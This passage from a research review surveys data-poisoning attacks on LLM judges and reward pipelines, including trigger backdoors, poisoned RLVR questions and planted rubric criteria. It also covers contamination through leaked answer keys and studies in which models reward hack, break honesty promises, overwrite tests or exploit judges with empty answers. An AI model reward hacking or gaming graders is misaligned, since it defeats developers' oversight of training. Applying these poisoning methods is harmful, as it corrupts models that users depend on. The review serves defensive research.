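| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Text and scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 1.60 |
| Text, scores and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 1.62 |

Merging removed nearly all of the strongest attack's effect but did not weaken the text-only attack, which was the weakest of the three and the closest to what a web author could do. In the text-only case, merging also reduced the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 55% to 35%.

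Merging offered less protection when the judge compared pairs of answers. Against the strongest attack, it cut the attacker's share of wins from 95% to 59%, still far above the 22.5% before the poisoning. Against the text-only attack, the attacker's share rose from 31% to 46%, though part of that rise could be chance because the test had only 80 questions. These defence tests used the rare word, so they don't show how well merging works against the less conspicuous triggers. Hillel and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks that target the merging process itself, so a supplier who expects developers to merge a judge may be able to prepare for it.

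The alternatives did worse against the strongest attack. Further training on clean data reduced the average score from 4.90 to 2.79, but this requires data the developer already knows to be clean. Giving the judge five worked examples reduced the score only to 4.65. Looking for the trigger was also unreliable. One detector flagged 94% of the answers that contained the rare word, but also 82.5% of those that didn't.

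### Poisoned questions with an honest verifier

Training with verifiable rewards uses a program to check answers, so no judge has to learn from examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that such training is essentially robust to preference poisoning because it has no preference labels for an attacker to change. However, the questions are also training data, and an attacker could still tamper with them.

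Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added about 200 poisoned items to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, or roughly 2% of the data. Each item combined an ordinary problem and its correct solution with a harmful request. The attack left the verifier unchanged. The verifier checked only the solution to the problem, so a response could comply with the harmful request and still earn the full reward. A response that refused without solving the problem earned nothing.

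The researchers tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave harmful responses in 61% to 76% of cases, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. The average deterioration given in the abstract is 73%, but the harmful response rate in the main results averages 69%, about 54 percentage points above the clean models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones, and they solved ordinary problems just as well.

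Guo and colleagues also compared this attack with poisoning at other stages of training. Training the model to imitate about 50 poisoned answers was enough to produce a similar effect on familiar kinds of request. The backdoor from reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds of harmful request, and four defences reduced its success rate by only about 10 percentage points on average. Poisoning RLHF was the least effective, which agrees with Rando and Tramèr's findings.

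The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which a developer could spot more easily than a single word. Guo and colleagues used the attack only to make models comply with harmful requests, and they consider it currently impractical for tasks such as classification.

Rubrics could have the same weakness. A judge using a rubric that covers only correctness and completeness would ignore harmful text beside the solution, just as the verifier did. A separate safety criterion that applies to every question would give the judge a reason to lower the score. Guo and colleagues did not test this.

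### How much poison is needed

The amount of poisoned data differs widely across these studies. The table gives approximate numbers. Where a paper doesn't state the number, it is calculated from the reported share and dataset size.

| Study | Attacker's control | Examples altered | Share of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Text, scores and choice of examples | 1,000 | 1% | Judge's score rises to about 4.5 out of 5 |
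| Rando and Tramèr | Requests and labels | 212 | 0.5% | Reward model often prefers the harmful answer |
| Rando and Tramèr | Requests and labels | 2,100 | 5% | Backdoor reaches the chatbot |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 100 | 1% | Model picks false news in 73% of two-option questions |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 200 | 10% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | 5,000 | 50% | False claim in 16% of open answers |
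| Guo and colleagues | Questions and solutions | 200 | 2% | Harmful responses in 61% to 76% of cases |

A few hundred examples can change which answer a model prefers. Changing what the model writes usually took thousands of examples in the experiments with annotators and votes, although about 200 were enough to make it write insecure code.

Coordinated errors do far more damage than random ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped preference labels at random while training two small reward models. Halving the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers took 16% wrong labels in one model and 33% in the other. Random errors partly cancel out because they point in different directions, while an attacker's examples all point the same way. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can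 only add preferences to a dataset may need to add many.

The best-known figure for how many documents it takes to poison a model is 250. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

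The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The result contradicted the common assumption that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

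Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues also found this pattern with two-option questions. A developer therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute an attack.

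Steering a judge might take more than 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, since the model can ignore everything in the text except the trigger. A backdoored judge has to read the question, answer and rubric, give a valid score, and grade normally when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

The attacker's access also differed, because each poisoned pretraining document contained both the trigger and the gibberish meant to follow it. A web author can supply an answer with an unusual feature but usually can't attach a score to it. In *BADJUDGE*, most of the attack's effect disappeared when the attacker couldn't control the scores.

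The gibberish backdoor would also have to persist through the rest of training. Souly and colleagues did not run the later training stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or a judge. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The type of feature may matter most. A made-up trigger phrase doesn't occur in clean data, so adding more clean data gives the model no examples that contradict the poison. This is a likely reason why the required number of poisoned examples stayed so constant, though Souly and colleagues did not test it. If an attacker wants to promote a brand or an opinion instead, clean data can contradict the poison, because honest answers mention the brand or opinion too.

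Suppose 1% of the honest answers in a judge's training data mention a brand, with an average score of 3 out of 5, and an attacker adds 250 answers that mention it and have a score of 5. If there are 10,000 honest answers, 100 of them mention the brand, and the attack raises the average score of answers mentioning it to 4.4. If there are a million, 10,000 mention it, and the average rises only to 3.05. If the attacker's answers instead contain a secret trigger that no honest answer contains, the average score of answers with the trigger is 5 in both cases. An attacker therefore needs more examples to promote the brand in a larger dataset, but could need about the same number for a secret trigger at any size. No study has measured that number for judges across different model and dataset sizes, so it may be more or less than 250.

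## Training text that describes how models are graded

A policy can learn about its grader from its own training text, even if nobody has tampered with the rubric, the judge or the judge's training data. Suppose the policy's pretraining text includes many claims that AI graders give extra credit to answers that name brand X. The policy may then start naming the brand, even though no rubric mentions it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model acts on information from its training documents that isn't in the user's request.

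Such pages could also help a planted criterion take effect, because it has no effect until at least one answer in a group meets it. If the policy names brand X in 0.1% of its answers, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one such answer. If training on the pages raised the rate to 5%, the chance would be 56%, and the reward could then reinforce naming the brand.

### Documents about what graders prefer

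In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents that described biases in reward models. Another language model had written the documents to resemble ordinary pretraining text. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that were described in the documents but not included in this later training. Because the later training rewarded exploitation, the result doesn't show that training on the documents alone would have led the model to exploit the biases.

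*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of training documents that describe what a grader rewards. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had not had safety training, and trained two copies of each. One copy was trained on documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences and never how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

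In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader described as rewarding task completion | Grader described as rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents. Reading about a grader that rewards honesty made it far more honest, while reading about one that rewards task completion changed little. The experiment shows that descriptions of graders can strongly affect the model's behavior, but not that they can make an honest model dishonest.

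A policy's earlier training also affects how strongly it responds. In tests of coding style, such as choosing between two ways of writing a loop, later o3 checkpoints generally followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version of it that had learned to reward hack.

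### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study that Anthropic published in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested training on text about reward hacking itself. They used two sets of documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set describes Claude as exploiting flaws in its reward whenever it can, and the other describes it as never doing so and following the user's intent. Neither set contains examples of reward hacking, and both use vocabulary related to it about equally often.

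The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other. They gave the models tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing phone review from a list of specifications. The table shows the results for the largest model in an internal series and for a version of Haiku, Anthropic's small model.

| Measure | Model | Before | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
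|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Largest | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward | Largest | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking nearly doubled in both models, though from a low rate. The measure is also loose, because one criterion is overly complex or pretentious language, which can appear in an answer that isn't reward hacking. Another large model in the series showed no increase. More serious misconduct was rare. After a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku trained on the "always hacks" documents tried to overwrite the code that tested its answers 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% for Haiku trained on neither set.

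Hu and colleagues then tried more realistic methods for the later training, either supervised training on example conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both removed the increase in test overwriting and most of the increase in deception, although in one variant of reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5%, compared with 0.1%.

Subtler effects partly survived later training. Reward hacking stayed slightly higher after every method, though some differences could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning tended to leave more of the documents' influence than supervised training, probably because it reinforces the model's own answers, while supervised training supplies answers from outside. Hu and colleagues tested the methods separately and expect that using them in sequence, as developers commonly do, would remove more of the influence.

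The influence of training documents can also disappear and come back. In another experiment, supervised training reduced reasoning about reward to a very low level in all the models. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and reward hacks. All the models began to hack more, but those trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

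### Pretraining text about AI conduct

Anthropic's researchers added their documents after pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained models from scratch to see how text about AI affects a model's later behavior. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with three variations. One had most text about AI removed, and the other two each had about 1% synthetic documents added, showing AI systems behaving badly in one and well in the other.

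The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and a choice between two actions. One question is whether an AI system designing its successor should make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
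|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Each covered question had about 2,800 matching documents for each kind of conduct, so the middle column partly measures recall of familiar scenarios. In the last column, which is a fairer test of general conduct, the documents about bad conduct had no effect, while those about good conduct still worked very well.

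The difference remained after identical later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about bad conduct also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. However, adding documents about bad conduct only near the end of pretraining produced a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

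### When rewards contradict the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary examples can override training on a large amount of text. Their models assigned ships to trade routes in a fictional world. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced that to 13%.

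The two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking a model what it values may not reveal whether a document has changed its behaviour.

The effect also depended on how the task was taught. In a test with another model, training on text about the charter increased charter-following by 34% compared with a control model when the researchers taught the task with examples. The increase was only 8% when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

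These results suggest that a false description of a grader would have little lasting effect if the actual rewards contradicted it. Such a description would matter more when the rewards fit several explanations, as they did in the ambiguous examples.

Documents can also backfire. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The model accepted the claim and defended it in debates. But when the researchers trained it on coding problems with exploitable tests, it was quicker to learn to cheat than a model that had not been trained on the documents. It also did worse on misalignment tests afterwards, with scores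 of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for reward hackers that had not been trained on the documents.

Jose and Stastny argue that documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an existing one. In a separate test, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views made reward-hacking models express those views. A claim that graders favor brand X would also introduce a new association, so it may be easier to plant than a claim that contradicts what the model has already learned.

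### How much of this text is on the web

The experiments used far more concentrated text than a model would normally read.

| Study | Synthetic text | Share of the training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | About 20 million tokens | All |
| Hu and colleagues | 92 or 150 million tokens, read three times | All |
| Jose and Stastny | About 200 million tokens | Half |
| Baines and colleagues, main experiment | 190 million tokens | Half |
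| Tice and colleagues | About 5.5 billion tokens | About 1% |

The filter that Tice and colleagues used to remove discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, which is the closest figure for ordinary web text. The filter covered AI in general and negative portrayals of fictional machines, and text about what graders reward is probably a tiny part of that. The figure therefore doesn't show that the web contains more relevant text than the experiments did. None of the five studies measured how much web text describes what graders reward.

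Højmark and colleagues used about 10 million tokens, or 4,600 documents, to describe one party's preference. That would be 0.002% of a pretraining set of 500 billion tokens, a lower density than any of the five studies tested. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, but these demonstrated the behaviour instead of describing what a grader rewards, so their study doesn't show whether descriptions would work at such a low density. Hu and colleagues expect that more capable models may be affected by lower concentrations of such text.

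### Leaked rubrics and answer keys

Training data can also include the grading text for a specific test. A leaked answer key lets a model recall the answer without solving the problem. A leaked rubric can help even when many answers are acceptable, because it lists the points that earn credit. The model may then score well on the test without being any better at similar tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for signs of leaked grading rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for AI agents, asks for a four-part choral harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In normal use, an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier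 Kimi K3.

The choral example is weak evidence by itself, because music textbooks give standard vocal ranges. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper cites, provides stronger evidence. They edited a task so that its instructions contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the hidden rule. It may have read the hidden tests or learned their rules from rewards while training on the same tasks.

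The evidence is clearer for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85.4% of those in OpenBookQA, a science test, with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

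To estimate how much the leaks affect scores, the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment can lower a score far too much. ERNIE had solved every HumanEval problem, so its adjusted score of 3.7% is just the share of problems with no detected leak. On the OpenBookQA questions with no detected leak, it still answered about 97% correctly, close to its overall 98.6%. The leaks may have added little to its OpenBookQA score, or the strict matching rule may have missed questions the model had memorized less exactly.

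Models that search the web can find answer keys without having trained on them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found that such leaks raised performance by up to 4% in six medical tests. In MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the research agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of them. If a policy searches the web during training, as DR Tulu's does, finding a key could also raise its reward. Training would then reinforce searching for keys instead of doing the intended research.

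### What canary strings can and can't do

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a test's creators put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. The LessWrong forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the idea to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests from 2022.

The string can also reveal a leak after training. If a model reproduces a long random string, its training data almost certainly contained it, though perhaps in a discussion of the test rather than the test itself. The test may still have leaked if the model can't reproduce the string, because models don't memorise everything and someone may have copied the questions without the string.

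*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, checks for near matches as well as exact ones, in case a model changes a character or omits part of the string. The benchmark uses the same string in its public files and its private questions. If a model reproduces the string and its developers never had access to the public files, the paper treats this as a sign that the private questions leaked. It would be hard to establish that the developers never had access, because they may have obtained a copy through a web crawl. Using a different string for the private questions would avoid this problem.

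Canary strings keep marked pages out of training data only if developers choose to filter for them, and they don't stop an agent from opening a marked page during a test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes putting them in any material that agents could use to cheat, so that an agent that repeats one reveals it has seen the material. Canary strings offer less protection against manipulated grading text. Someone who plants a false claim has no reason to mark the page, and if a rubric writer turns a marked page into criteria, those criteria probably won't include the string.

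When there is no string to search for, developers can test whether a model is familiar with a dataset. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) give a model examples from a dataset and measure how its confidence changes. Examples usually make a model more confident about a dataset it hasn't seen, but can make it less confident about one it trained on.

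### Whether to remove discussion of grading

Removing all text about grading would prevent a policy from learning false claims about graders, but it would also remove knowledge that a model needs to write an exam, act as a judge or help a researcher find flaws in a reward. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the average score on seven general tests only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48. Those tests covered skills such as mathematics and factual recall, so they provide little evidence of how much filtering would harm a model's ability to act as a judge.

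Filtering was also less effective than adding documents about good conduct. Many of those documents describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so a filter for harmful ideas could remove the text that helped. The two sets of documents in the study by Hu and colleagues used similar vocabulary, so a keyword filter would have trouble separating the set that increased reward hacking from the set that reduced it.

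The case is stronger for removing specific material, such as test questions with their answers or the hidden rules of a particular grader. A model doesn't need these to understand grading in general, and they make its test scores less informative. Tice and colleagues also see a case for filtering detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help it work out when someone is watching. The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private*, which discusses the Anthropic study, similarly advises authors to limit public discussion of threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, but otherwise supports open sharing.

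## How reinforcement learning enlarges a grading error

A grading flaw that affects one answer in a hundred at the start of training can affect nearly all of them by the end, because each update makes the model produce more of the answers the flaw rewards, and these are rewarded again in the next round.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers mention brand X, and each round of training raises the odds of mentioning it by 5%. The share is 10% after 50 rounds, 57% after 100 and 94% after 150. The 5% is invented, and in real training the rate changes from round to round, but this kind of growth explains why a small flaw can go unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly.

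A flawed criterion has no effect when every answer in a group gets the same verdict on it. If each answer meets it with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains some that meet it and some that don't is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

Each answer has probability p of containing the feature that the flaw rewards. The chance that a group of eight includes both answers with the feature and answers without it is 0.8% when p is 0.1%, 99% when p is 50%, and 0.8% when p is 99.9%. The flaw is therefore harmless if the policy almost never produces the feature, and it changes little if nearly every answer already had the feature before training.

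### Random and systematic errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly in training with verifiable rewards. They conclude that the pattern of the errors matters more than how often they occur.

Random errors don't depend on what an answer says, apart from whether it is correct. Suppose a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. The average reward is then 1 − ρ⁻ for a correct answer and ρ⁺ for a wrong one, which leaves a difference of

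$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, it accepts correct answers 80% of the time. J is the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a theory, with supporting experiments, in which the sign of J determines whether the policy improves. The policy learns more slowly when J is positive but below 1, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative.

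Training can tolerate many random errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, where J was still 0.4.

Systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as a word or a layout, which the policy can learn to produce. The review describes an arithmetic experiment in which the grader accepted wrong answers containing a particular word. After training, 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When the feature was a common opening phrase, the share of correct answers levelled off at 64.3%. When another feature earned the reward only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

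A planted criterion is a systematic error because it rewards the same content every time, but that doesn't guarantee that the error will grow during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 programming tasks. One copy was graded with about three tests per task, which accepted some wrong programs, and the other with about 100 different tests per task. After 400 steps, the weaker tests had inflated the first copy's training reward by 8.4 points, but the two copies differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of reward that went to wrong programs had stayed level from the first steps, and it didn't grow in two other small models either.

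Zhang suggests that training selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests. The wrong programs also had little in common, so the model had no single trick to reuse across tasks. By analogy, a planted claim that boiling water removes lead might affect answers about lead and little else. A brand name or stock phrase could spread more easily because it fits into many answers.

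### Known biases inserted into a judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a test environment that is the closest controlled analogue to a manipulated grader. One judge scores each answer against a normal rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a feature the researchers have chosen. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately and can see when the total rises without any improvement in the rubric score.

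They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The features were particular words, good wishes to the reader, praise of the model's own answer, and a fixed layout. They defined the start of hacking as the point when both the gap between the total and rubric scores and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had passed set thresholds.

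| Rewarded feature | Questions | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Good wishes | VerInstruct | No hacking | – |
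| Fixed layout | HealthBench | No hacking | – |

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it was less common. Features that accompany good answers can spread along with them, before the bonus has had much effect. Within each set of questions, hacking began earlier for features with higher odds ratios, although each set had only three runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the two runs without hacking were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

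Once hacking began, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to write. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 barely changed how fast the layout spread after hacking began.

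The trained models also did worse at their tasks than a model trained without the bonus. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8 and the normally trained model 47.4, but the model that learned to praise itself scored only 36.1. The damage was less visible on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers. The model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, slightly above the original model's 10.3, even though its score for following instructions had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7.

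### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether software could use the records a developer would normally have to find when hacking began. Their detection agent is a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It has access to the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. For comparison, they gave the same logs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on several models. They also tested two simpler monitors that read samples of the policy's reasoning and answers.

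| Detector | Total error across runs, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 0 of 6 |
| Simple monitor without scores | 217 | 3 of 6 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 300 | 3 of 6 |

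The best detector was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. Most of its error came from the fixed-layout run, where the change was gradual and the starting point is uncertain. The simple monitors examined each sampled step separately, so they couldn't compare early answers with later ones. This made a sudden rise in answers ending with good wishes hard to detect, because each such answer looks normal on its own.

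All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the detectors would raise a false alarm. The agent also worked on completed logs and did not have to stop a run in progress. Even after a correct alert, the developer would still have to work out whether the cause was a biased judge, a careless criterion or a planted one.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Ordinary judges have exploitable flaws that nobody inserted. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one they found when a training run collapsed. The policy had started to write answers of fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these answers as correct even though it had the reference answer.

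The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty or nearly empty answers, such as a blank space or a punctuation mark. On a set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 0.7%. Larger judges didn't always accept fewer of them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51%, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 9%.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, with each opening sentence labelled incorrect. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty answers on most tests, though the larger one still accepted up to 5% on one set. The smaller one agreed closely with human graders on normal answers, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more.

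This training wouldn't protect against a planted criterion, because an answer that recommends brand X has real content.

### Predicting which flaw the policy will exploit

A judge can have a serious flaw that never affects training because the policy doesn't find it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

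$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

The expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain a given pattern, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is wrongly accepted half the time is rewarded about 5.1 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and is always accepted is rewarded about 0.8 times. The policy is more likely to exploit the first pattern, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

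Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns, seven judges and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The original policy produced the patterns only 19 times in nearly 175,000 answers, so they fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of these runs, and the policy's tendency to write the pattern alone identified it in only two. No exploitation occurred in the three runs without added patterns. In six further runs with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, the predictions recorded before training were all correct.

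Exploitation happened only on questions that the starting policy rarely solved. On these, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers at first, so an accepted pattern earned well above its group's average reward and had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easier questions, most answers earned the reward, so the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

Blocking one flaw may lead the policy to exploit another. In two repeat runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, with a delay of 10 to 20 steps. Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first, because another pattern that the judge accepts more often can later replace the first if the policy still produces it.

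### Judge failure and missing criteria

A better judge removes some of these flaws, but the rubric can be at fault too. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. A judge fails when it credits an answer for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. A rubric has an omission when it fails to penalise something the policy can do to improve its score, even if the judge's verdicts are all correct.

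The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models checked the verdicts but had no effect on the rewards. Before training, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the model's medical answers gave credit that most of the panel would have refused.

At each check during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous check. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel rejected 39% of this new credit at first and 65% by the end, so a growing share of what the policy was learning came from the judge's mistakes. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 10%, which covers all verdicts.

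The difference also appeared on HealthBench. The medical model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

The stronger judge didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. When the panel compared medical answers, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

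This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on the answer being correct or free of a fault. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding facts, warnings and headings, with little penalty for errors or padding. The study shows that these changes happened together but not that the rubrics caused them. Language models also made the overall comparisons, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting.

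The researchers propose a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking within about 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. This sign probably wouldn't reveal a planted criterion, because absorbing one would also shrink the gap.

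### What this implies for planted criteria

Planted criteria combine features of both problems. They reward a specific feature, like the bonus in CHERRL, but the judge is applying the rubric correctly. If the planted criterion were "recommends brand X", a more accurate judge would reward naming the brand more consistently. Most rubrics would also have no criterion that penalises an unnecessary recommendation.

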